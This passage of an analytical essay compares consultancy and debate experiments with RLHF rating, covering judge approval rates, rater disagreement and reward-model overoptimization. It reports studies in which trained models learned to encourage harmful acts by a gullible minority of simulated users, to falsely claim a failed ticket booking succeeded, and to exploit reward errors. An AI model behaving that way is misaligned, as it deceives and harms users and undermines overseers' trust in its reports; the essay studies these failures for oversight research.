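The even split made consultancy comparable with debate and also produced enough dishonest sessions to study. If the human consultants had been right 90% of the time, only about ten of the 96 sessions would have involved a false answer, and a success rate of 40% in ten sessions is hard to tell from 20% or 60%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives equal statistical power for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong as an advantage of the design. Michael and colleagues also had no basis for any other starting odds, because they had no trained model whose confidence in each answer they could show to the judge.

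Because we know the split between true and false answers, we can also estimate what would happen with a different split, such as a policy that is right 90% of the time. We assume that judges would approve 88% of its true answers and 40% of its false ones, as they did with the human consultants. This requires that the policy defends its mistakes as skillfully as a dishonest person would, its mistakes fall on questions no harder than the rest, and judges don't become more trusting when they learn how often it is right.

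Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are then true, and judges approve 792 of them. Of the 100 false answers, they approve 40 and reject 60. They are right about 852 answers, or 85%, which is more than 74% but less than the 90% someone would get by approving everything without reading it. With these approval rates, judges do better than approving everything only if less than about 83% of the policy's answers are true.

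Judging still helps when 90% of the policy's answers are true. Only 40 of the 832 approved answers are false, or 4.8%, compared with 10% before judging. But 108 of the 168 rejected answers, or 64%, are true. A judge who wanted only to be accurate, and who knew the policy's record, would therefore approve an answer even after hearing an unconvincing argument for it. If every rater reasoned this way, they would approve everything and the policy would learn nothing from the ratings.

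The same calculation for GPT-4 changes which consultant looks safer:

| Consultant | True answers approved | False answers approved | Judge accuracy if half of the answers are true | Judge accuracy if 90% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 88% | 40% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 80% | 75% |

Judges were more accurate with GPT-4 when half of the answers were false, because they were good at catching its lies. If 90% of the answers are true, they do worse with GPT-4, because they reject many of its honest arguments. Only the mix of true and false answers changes between the last two columns.

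Accuracy in a consultancy experiment depends on the mix of true and false answers, so it can't be carried over to RLHF, where the mix is different. The false approval rate doesn't depend on how many answers are false, so it can be carried over, at least as a starting point. It has to be read alongside the approval rate for true answers, because a rater who rejected everything would never approve a false one. Raters approved 40% of the human consultants' false answers and 88% of their true ones. A policy rewarded at those rates would earn more on average by telling the truth, but it would still be rewarded for a large share of its errors.

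### Judging the answer a model would give

Real policies don't make their mistakes at random, so it matters whether judges reject a model's own errors as reliably as assigned ones. Kenton and colleagues studied this with language models in every role. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the consultant, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

The experiments used nine tasks, each with 128 questions converted to have two options. In three tasks, only the consultant could see a text that helped with the answer: a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia passage from BoolQ, or an expert's explanation of a very hard science question from GPQA. In five others, the judge and the consultant had the same information. These tasks used exam questions from MMLU, school mathematics from GSM8K, logic puzzles from PrOntoQA, questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, and the GPQA questions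 without the explanation. The ninth task used college-level questions with images from MMMU.

When advocates were assigned their answers, judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy across the tasks. But debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone when nothing was hidden from the judge.

For open consultancy, the experimenters used only existing sessions, which included two runs of every question, one with the consultant on each side. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, showing it the text if there was one, and kept the run in which the consultant's assigned side matched this direct answer. In each run they kept, the experimenters had still assigned the consultant its side, which happened to be the one the model would have taken.

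Gemini's direct answers were correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. Judges mostly agreed with the consultant whether it was right or wrong, so they scored well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. Adding an opponent, which turned the consultancy into a debate, made judges far more likely to notice when the first model was wrong and only slightly less accurate when it was right.

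These results concern sincere error, since a direct answer is the model's best guess, made with no judge evaluating it. They are discouraging about whether feedback would correct mistakes that a model already makes, but the experiment doesn't test whether feedback would create new ones.

Judges rejected a smaller share of false answers in the open runs than in the assigned ones, although the same model had written the arguments in the same way. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions Gemini got wrong were harder than average. Suppose a consultant would get 84 of 100 questions right, and judges can reject a false answer 60% of the time on those 84 and 20% of the time on the other 16. Judges would reject about 54% of false answers if the experimenters assigned one to every question, but only 20% if false answers appeared only where the consultant was mistaken. The false approval rate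 would rise from 46% to 80% even though the consultant's arguments were no more persuasive.

This seriously confounds any test of whether arguing for one's own belief makes an advocate more convincing. It matters less for the comparison with RLHF, where a policy's sincere errors also tend to fall on hard questions. But it casts doubt on the assumption behind the 85% figure above, that mistakes are spread evenly. A false approval rate measured with assigned answers probably understates how often raters accept a good model's errors.

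The first version of the open results contained a mistake. In a comment on the paper, Roger was surprised that judges weaker than the consultant would have been more accurate if they had just trusted it. The researchers then checked their code and found that they had used the judge's direct answer, instead of the consultant's, to decide which runs to keep. In effect, the "open" consultant had been defending the answer the weaker model gave on its own. With the right filter, the weak judges' accuracy rose to roughly that of the consultant answering directly. The corrected result still supports the reading that judges who match the consultant's accuracy by agreeing with it contribute very little of their own.

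Roger and the researchers also disagreed about which figure to report. Roger proposed treating the trained consultant's answer as final. The researchers defended reporting the judge's verdict because they wanted to know what kind of feedback a consultant would receive in training. This is the right choice for a comparison with RLHF, since a policy learns from the verdicts.

Because each question has a run for each answer, such data could also show how often the false answer convinced a judge when the true answer to the same question did not. This would better predict what an advocate would do if it chose its own answer. Roger suggested a similar shortcut that requires no training, in which the model writes eight arguments for each answer and submits whichever of the 16 the judge finds most convincing. He noted that this would be unrealistic in one respect, because it gives the consultant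 perfect knowledge of the judge's preferences.

### What questioning adds

Consultancy lets the judge ask questions, and ordinary RLHF rating doesn't. It seems obvious that questions should help the judge, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found the opposite. They compared protocols by what an advocate gains from honesty, a measure they call the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log c − log i

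For the judge in the theory section who believed a truthful advocate with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A positive number means that honesty pays. Logarithms become infinite when a probability is zero, so for their results the researchers used a version based on squared errors:

−[(c − 1)² + i²] + [c² + (i − 1)²]

Expanding the squares leaves 2(c − i), so the measure ranges from −2 to 2, and half of it is the average gap between c and i.

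The researchers took 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible wrong solution to each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 served as advocates, and the two Claude models argued both with and without a calculator. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model with no calculator. In the setup that stood in for RLHF, the judge read one argument for one answer and gave a probability without asking questions.

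| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average gap between c and i |
|---|---|---|
| No advocate | 1.235 | 0.62 |
| One-sided argument, no questions | 1.229 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy with questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

Without an advocate, c is the judge's probability for the correct answer and i is its probability for the wrong one. A gap of 0.62 means GPT-4o-mini gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81% before hearing any argument. A one-sided argument left the reward for honesty unchanged, but a conversation with the consultant removed most of it. When two consultancies differed only in the length of the conversation, the longer one scored lower. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that interaction made the judge easier to manipulate.

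The design doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the two kinds of advocate had different prompts. Advocates writing one-sided arguments had the same prompt as debaters, with instructions to make the best possible case and give a plausible interpretation of the question that would make the answer right. Consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. This permission to mislead could explain some of the difference, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the questions.

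The choice of task also affects the result. GPT-4o-mini could already solve most of these problems, so a consultant could help it on few of them and mislead it on many. The judges in the QuALITY experiments, by contrast, knew nothing about the story and depended on others to quote evidence from it. With one hundred problems, the drop from 1.23 to about 0.3 isn't a fluke, but the experiment used a single small judge, so we can't conclude that people or stronger models would be talked out of correct answers in the same way. The setup is also an imperfect stand-in for RLHF, because the judge saw one argument at a time instead of several side by side.

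Other experiments varied the number of rounds, with mixed results. When Khan and colleagues extended consultancy to as many as six rounds, language-model judges became more accurate. Honest and dishonest consultants both became less convincing as the questions continued, but the dishonest ones must have lost more, since accuracy rose. The researchers think asking questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. Kenton and colleagues cut their exchanges from three rounds to one and saw no significant change.

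Khan and colleagues compared two versions of consultancy with human judges. In the interactive version, the judge questioned the consultant. In the static version, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions and the judge only read the transcript. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Because the consultant was questioned in both, the result shows only that it made little difference who asked the questions.

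Questioning can also be a slow way to learn. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges gained about 0.01 bits of information per round from human consultants, compared with 0.09 bits from debates between people. One bit is enough to settle an even choice. After the deduction for extra rounds, judges of consultancies averaged −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have scored by reporting even odds at the start and leaving. A few confident mistakes are enough to produce such a score, even for judges who are right 74% of the time.

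The kind of material a consultant can be made to produce seems to matter more than the number of questions. When Khan and colleagues removed the tool that marks quotations as genuine and let the experts rely on argument alone, judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. Judges who saw only quotations did better than those who saw quotations and argument together. Verified quotations were therefore helping the side that was right, while persuasive argument was on balance helping the wrong side. A rater who reads a fluent answer with no checkable source has only the persuasive prose, and being able to ask for more of it wouldn't help much.

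### Judges who know the AI is usually right

The judges in most of these experiments expected the consultant to be wrong as often as right. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which is closer to what a rater of a modern assistant would assume.

In one study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, so few participants could rely on what they already knew. Each person first gave a probability for each option, then talked freely with GPT-3.5 and gave new probabilities. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5's direct answer was correct on three of the four.

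Participants answered correctly about 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% of the time after it. Accepting the AI's direct answer would have given 75%. Talking to the AI moved participants toward its answer whether it was right or wrong, multiplying their odds on that answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. The larger shift toward right answers shows that they had some ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

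The published counts give approximate approval rates. Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the AI's direct answer was wrong. Of these participants, 72 still ended up with the correct answer and 120, or about 62%, did not. On the remaining questions, participants sided with the AI's correct answer about 82% of the time. The 62% false approval rate is well above the 40% for dishonest human consultants, although GPT-3.5 was not trying to deceive anyone. The studies differ in their questions, participants and consultants, so the difference may not be due entirely to trust in the AI. But it is consistent with Michael's warning that judges might stop paying attention to a model that is usually right.

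In 20 of the 72 successes, GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant did not have to catch an error. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this would work on a model that deceives competently, or on one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other. Looking for contradictions works best on weak models, and current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5.

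The other study gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

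The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. In their view, participants who found that one of GPT-4's claims was accurate took it as support for the conclusion too. This is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it, because an honest search on a hard question may also turn up more support for the wrong answer. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time, about as often as the rest. If reading GPT-4's answer first had badly distorted people's judgment, these ten might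 have been expected to do better, but they are too few to settle the question, and their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

Whatever the cause, 20 minutes with a search engine did not make people more doubtful of wrong answers. This matters for RLHF because a rater who works through many comparisons in a day will usually have less time than that for each one.

In the study with GPT-3.5, reading an argument for each of the two options before the conversation began seemed to help. The half of participants who did this were not significantly more accurate overall, but they were right more often on the questions where the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Of the study's conditions, reading both arguments first most resembles the side-by-side ranking that InstructGPT's raters did.

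## Preference data: what raters are asked to judge

In RLHF, the prompts come mostly from users or from the raters themselves, and few look like an attempt to fool anyone. Experiments with lying consultants may therefore describe a case too rare to matter much for training, but that depends on what counts as adversarial and on how a policy responds to rare prompts.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

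A user may be hostile, meaning they try to get something harmful out of the model. A question may be misleading, meaning its false answer is easier to defend than its true one (i > c). An advocate may be deceptive, meaning they try to make the judge believe something false.

Half of the sessions in assigned consultancy require a deceptive advocate. The questions are probably also misleading more often than in everyday use, because Michael and colleagues chose hard questions and kept the most tempting wrong answer. Assigned consultancy has no hostile users, while red-team data has many, because it comes from people deliberately provoking bad behavior. But raters of red-team data often aren't judging which answer is true. For example, if someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, a more accurate answer is worse.

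We can therefore infer little about the other kinds from a count of one. If a developer deletes every hostile prompt, the data can still include a sincere question about contract law whose wrong answer sounds better than the right one. A question also doesn't become misleading because an advocate is deceptive. People accept falsehoods even when nobody is trying to deceive them, as many of Recchia and colleagues' participants did with GPT-3.5's honest mistakes.

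Misleading questions matter most for RLHF because they are the ones for which training rewards a false answer. They are also the hardest to count. A hostile prompt is usually recognizable from its wording, but identifying a misleading question requires knowing both the true answer and which answer raters would prefer.

### What people ask for

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT also sorted the prompts by type. Ouyang and colleagues report that 45.6% asked the model to generate text, 11.2% to brainstorm and 6.6% to rewrite something, 63% in total. Another 15% were questions, and 5% asked the model to classify things or extract information from a text. The rest were chat, summaries and miscellaneous requests.

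Anthropic's early data had far more hostile prompts, because Anthropic asked crowdworkers to write them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the workers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply when asking for help, and the more harmful one when red-teaming, which meant trying to provoke harmful replies. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 and 2,000, so the red-team share of all comparisons fell from 49% to 27%. Because these shares depend on how Anthropic assigned the work, they don't show how often real users seek harm.

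Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a newer public dataset, from about 40,000 prompts in real chatbot conversations, and filtered out the potentially unsafe ones before raters saw them. Of the remaining prompts, 46% were general requests, 22% were about code, 20% were in languages other than English, and 12% were about science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

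LMArena runs a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers votes from mid-2025 and classifies about 26% of prompts as coding, 12% as creative writing and 7% as mathematics, though a prompt can fall into more than one category. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) grouped the same data by topic and classified about 30% of prompts as programming. They think this reflects developers' interests more than the wider public's.

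Records of how people use chatbots offer another way to estimate the mix. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sorted short English prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. It counted 26,070 open-ended prompts and 8,817 closed-ended ones, such as yes/no questions.

| Data | Prompts that often have a checkable answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT rankings (Ouyang and colleagues) | Questions, classification, extraction | 20% |
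| HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | Code and STEM | 34% |
| Arena votes (LMArena) | Coding and mathematics | up to 33% |
| WildChat prompts (*Artificial Hivemind*) | Closed-ended prompts | 25% |

None of these categories exactly matches "has a checkable answer". Many different programs can solve the same coding problem, the closed-ended prompts include some narrowly defined writing tasks, and some of HelpSteer3's general requests must be factual questions. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar split using a different method, in which a language model judged that 75% of 500 WildChat queries had more than one valid answer. A reasonable estimate is that between a fifth and a third of prompts have an answer that someone could mark right or wrong.

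Most of the others ask for writing or advice. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses of ChatGPT. The data cover accounts that individuals manage, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) states that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

When a user asks for a poem or a friendlier email, the rater chooses between two drafts, neither of which is simply false. Assigned consultancy has no equivalent choice. But answers to open-ended requests can still contain false statements, such as wrong opening hours in a travel plan or wrong dates in a short biography. *WildClaims* (2025) looked for factual claims in 3,000 WildChat conversations and estimated that between 18% and 51% contained some that needed verification, depending on the method. Methods that agreed fairly well with human judgments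 gave estimates as high as 76%. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) studied almost 490,000 replies that users sent to chatbots and found that 75% followed a checkable claim or a recommendation.

Factual accuracy is relevant to many more comparisons than the prompt categories suggest, but it is usually one consideration among several. A rater may prefer the livelier of two biographies even though it gets a date wrong. The reward model then learns from a preference for the whole text, including the wrong date.

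### The rater's task

A judge in consultancy is scored on finding the correct answer and learns afterwards what it was. A rater usually has no answer key, so the instructions largely determine how much weight truth gets. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. But the researchers didn't expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking on them.

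Raters' working conditions have since improved, at least in some projects. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, and required a relevant degree for STEM prompts and professional experience for code. They encouraged raters to check claims with a search engine but banned them from using language models. Under the guidelines, raters scored each answer on five scales, wrote 50 to 250 words about its helpfulness, and said which answer was better and by how much. The average comparison involved about 2,600 characters of earlier conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each, or roughly 1,000 words in total. Unlike the judge of a QuALITY story, these raters could read everything the model was given, and could look for outside evidence.

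Raters may not find or believe evidence even when they have access to it. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, 20 minutes of online research didn't make participants more doubtful of GPT-4's wrong answers. Payment by the task can also discourage checking, because a worker who spends 20 minutes on one comparison earns less per hour. About 80% of Anthropic's data came from Mechanical Turk, which usually pays this way. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on a platform that made hourly pay simple, but the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster. For HelpSteer3, one contractor set pay according to the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, and the other ensured at least the local minimum wage.

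Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that rating AI answers is getting harder because people are using AI for more complex tasks, whose results are difficult to verify. They say raters' accuracy depends partly on time pressure, expertise and incentives. They also suggest giving raters an AI assistant that points out flaws, which would provide some of the criticism that comes from an opponent in debate.

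Raters often disagree. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers chose the same answer only about 63% of the time, compared with 73% among InstructGPT's contractors. In *TaP* (2025), agreement among people who judged 300 pairs was close to 80%. To see what such figures mean, suppose that two raters each pick the better answer with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Then

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

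Agreement of 63% implies that each rater picks the better answer about 75% of the time, and agreement of 73% implies about 84%. But "better" here only means the answer raters tend to prefer, so two raters who believe the same polished falsehood still count as agreeing. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that some disagreement isn't error, because people want different things from an answer. It also warns that pairwise comparison tends to favor assertive or rhetorically striking answers.

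Cleaning the data can even worsen the effect of misleading questions. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per comparison, on a scale from −3 to 3, and kept the three that agreed most. If four raters give the false answer a 2 and a fifth, who has looked up the facts, gives it a −2, this procedure keeps three of the 2s and drops the only informed rating. If there are only three raters and they split two to one in the same way, it discards the whole comparison because the ratings are too far apart. This is a sensible way to remove careless ratings, but it can also remove careful ones that differ from the majority. The dataset's very high agreement score (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) therefore describes only the ratings that survived the filter.

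*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes a different remedy, a variant of the Bradley–Terry model that accounts for how well each person's choice is likely to reflect what they value, given what they know. In a test with unreliable raters, the variant produced reward models that put more weight on factual accuracy.

Raters are also limited in what they can teach about truth because the answers they compare often come from the same model or similar ones, so both are usually right or both wrong. Suppose a model answers checkable questions correctly 90% of the time, and the rater sees two independent attempts. Both are right in 81% of comparisons and both are wrong in 1%, so they differ in correctness in only 18%. If a quarter of prompts are checkable, raters can use the correctness of the main answer to choose between attempts in only 4.5% of all comparisons. At 99%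 accuracy, the share falls to about 0.5%. Two attempts by one model also tend to repeat the same mistakes, which lowers these figures further. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by always pairing answers from two different models, chosen from a pool of 17.

In an assigned consultancy, the judge always decides which answer is true, whereas ordinary preference data mostly records other things, and sometimes hardly any preference at all. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts in the LMArena data that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The models' replies often barely differed, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time. Votes like these are mostly noise, but where voters share a taste for warmth or confidence, a model trained on their votes can learn that taste and apply it to answers where the truth matters.

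### Why rare prompts can still matter

Suppose, using invented figures, that a quarter of prompts are checkable and that 8% of those, or 2% of all prompts, are misleading. Assume for simplicity that every prompt has one right and one wrong answer. The policy starts out right 90% of the time on every kind of prompt. The right answer gets 0.2 more reward than the wrong one, except on the misleading prompts, where it gets 0.2 less.

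The odds formula from the theory section gives the accuracy after training. If the policy can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt, the formula uses only the average reward gap, which is 0.98 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.192 in favor of the right answer. If the policy can distinguish them, the formula applies to each kind separately, using its own reward gap.

| Prompts | Before training | Can't tell them apart, β = 0.05 | Can tell them apart, β = 0.05 | Can tell them apart, β = 0.025 |
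|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 98% where the truth earns more | 90% | 99.8% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| The 2% where the falsehood earns more | 90% | 99.8% | 14% | 0.3% |
| All prompts | 90% | 99.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

Average accuracy is at least 98% in all three trained cases, but accuracy on the misleading prompts ranges from almost perfect to almost zero. A random sample of 100 answers would include two answers to misleading prompts on average, and none 13% of the time.

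In this example, RLHF removes most of the errors that raters would reject but increases the number they would approve, which occur on misleading prompts. Out of a million answers, the untrained policy gets 100,000 wrong, 2,000 of them on misleading prompts. After training at β = 0.05, a policy that can tell the prompts apart gets only about 19,000 wrong, but about 17,000 of those are on misleading prompts.

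If most prompts are harmless, we can expect few problems on average, but that gives little reassurance about the worst case. How much the worst case matters depends on the actual share of misleading prompts, what happens when people believe the false answers, and how well the policy can distinguish these prompts from others. It can do so without detecting that a question is misleading, as long as some feature of the prompt, such as its topic, correlates with higher rewards for false answers.

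### Models that targeted a vulnerable minority

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn to recognize a minority this small. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Over several rounds, the model talked to simulated users, another language model supplied the ratings, and the researchers trained the model on them. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers, without comparisons or a separate reward model.

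In one set of conversations, users told a model acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs. Most users rated sound advice highly, but a few, whom the researchers call gameable, gave high ratings to encouragement instead. Background notes hinted at the kind of user, for example by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. This also happened when the notes didn't describe the gameable users as gullible, so the model could use other cues.

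Standard tests would have missed this. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The average in the example above similarly hides the failure.

In another of their experiments, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but began talking users out of booking.

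The main weakness of this evidence is that the ratings were simulated. The researchers decided what gameable users would reward, so the 2% figure shows what training can exploit, but we don't know how many real people rate this way. Paid raters are also harder to target. As Williams and colleagues point out, the policy normally has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share on average. Anthropic's crowdworkers were an exception, because they wrote the conversations themselves and could reveal something about themselves in them. But even without information about the rater, the policy still receives the question. If most raters misjudge a certain kind of medical claim, the policy can learn to make that claim whenever the subject comes up.

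Later evidence from a deployed system supports the concern about user feedback, though not the targeting. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models trained to predict when users would give a thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often gave none to useful clarifying questions. The share of positive ratings also varied between kinds of conversation, so a model could predict ratings well by recognizing the kind of conversation instead of judging the answer. The developers kept the predictions only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers.

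### Whether honesty on ordinary prompts generalizes

The best reply to the 2% example is that models may learn general habits instead of a separate rule for each kind of prompt. A policy that learns to report facts accurately from thousands of ordinary requests might also do so on a misleading question, even if raters would have preferred the falsehood. In the table, this is the policy that can't distinguish between the two kinds of prompt, and it answers 99.8% of the misleading ones correctly.

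InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions and so are closer to misleading questions than ordinary prompts are. On tasks that depended on a supplied text, such as summarization, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF improved their larger models' results on TruthfulQA, and that the gain grew with model size. Their raters had been asked to reward honesty but did little fact-checking.

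Ratings may explain only part of the InstructGPT results, because the model was also trained to imitate answers written by contractors. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size. TruthfulQA also tests falsehoods that are popular on the internet, and a particular group of raters may reward different ones.

Williams and colleagues came closer to testing the reply directly. They mixed other preference data, including Anthropic's, into each round of training, hoping to keep the model well behaved. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on the safety benchmarks. Models that had learned harmful behavior in one setting also often showed it in others.

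These findings are compatible. A habit spreads to new prompts when nothing in training rewards the model for treating them differently, which fits the gains on TruthfulQA. When a different answer consistently gets a higher reward on some recognizable group of prompts, good behavior on other prompts does much less to stop the model from learning that answer. More capable models can probably recognize smaller groups, so the argument from good habits may weaken as models improve. Developers have to test misleading questions separately to find out which case applies, because the two policies in the example differ by less than two percentage points on a random sample of prompts.

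## Theory and measurement: the reward model as the judge being optimized against

When an RLHF policy learns to give a false answer to a misleading question, it may be exploiting a mistake by the raters or an error in the reward model. Consultancy with a human judge has no reward model, so it can only reveal human mistakes.

### Three rewards and two errors

To tell the two apart, we need three numbers for each answer. Correctness is how good the answer really is, which for a simple factual question is 1 or 0. The human rating is the score raters would give the answer if they saw it. The reward-model score is the number that training pushes up. Wen and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024 to study whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people. If all three use the same scale, then

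score − correctness = (rating − correctness) + (score − rating)

The first bracket is the rater error and the second is the reward-model error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole difference as a single "proxy gap" and traces both flattery and fabricated reasoning to it. A single gap is enough to explain why training goes wrong, but comparing RLHF with consultancy requires keeping the two errors separate.

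Here is an invented example with two answers to the same question:

| | Correct answer | Polished false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Human rating | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Reward-model score | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Rater error | −0.30 | +0.50 |
| Reward-model error | −0.10 | +0.25 |

The raters badly overrate the false answer but still prefer the correct one, so training on their ratings would favor the correct answer. Training on the reward model's scores favors the false answer, because the reward model adds its own error to the raters'. On the false answer, the raters' error is twice as large as the reward model's, but neither error alone is enough to reverse the ranking.

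An error in the reward model's score does harm only if it favors some answers over others. A score that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimizing it is safe (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*).

In a consultancy with a human judge, the judge's verdict is the final result, so the only errors are the judge's. Dishonest human consultants won 40% of their sessions by exploiting those errors. An RLHF policy can gain from the human raters' errors or from the reward model's errors in predicting their ratings, and its reward does not distinguish between the two.

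### A rare output with the highest reward

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model has three possible outputs for a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, which the preference data reward even though it doesn't make an output better.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
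|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Output C is the worst of the three, but it gets the highest reward, because 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64.

Before training, the reward looks like a good guide to quality: their correlation is 0.88. When two sampled outputs differ, the reward ranks them correctly about 92% of the time, since it fails only in comparisons that include C.

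Gans shows that as the KL penalty's strength β approaches zero, the policy comes to produce only C, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also gives the stages in between:

| β | Probability of C | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
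| 0.02 | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

Training helps at first, because it replaces B with A. Quality peaks at about 0.86 when β is near 0.035, and when β is below about 0.008, the policy is worse than it was before training. The reward rises the whole time, so a developer who watches only the reward won't notice the decline.

The spurious feature could come from either error, since raters may like it themselves. But C's rarity makes a reward-model error likely. Only about 4% of random pairs include C, so the reward model trains on few examples of how raters judge it, and misjudging it adds little to the training loss. The policy only has to produce C occasionally by chance, because each time it does, the high reward makes C more likely. As Wahi notes, the optimizer doesn't need any representation of the flaw, because favoring high-scoring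 outputs is enough.

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from the starting policy, does the same search without any training. The chance that at least one answer is C is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 2% for a judge who reads one answer, but 8% for a reward model that scores four, 28% for one that scores 16 and 73% for one that scores 64. The average quality of the answer kept is 0.84 with four samples, 0.76 with 16 and 0.54 with 64.

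### Where the true reward peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall using InstructGPT's prompts and methods. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons. They used these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

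They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 16 samples give about 1.8 and 1,000 give about 5.9. The gold model's score, relative to the starting policy, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes how quickly optimization improves results at first, and b describes how strongly it worsens them later. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

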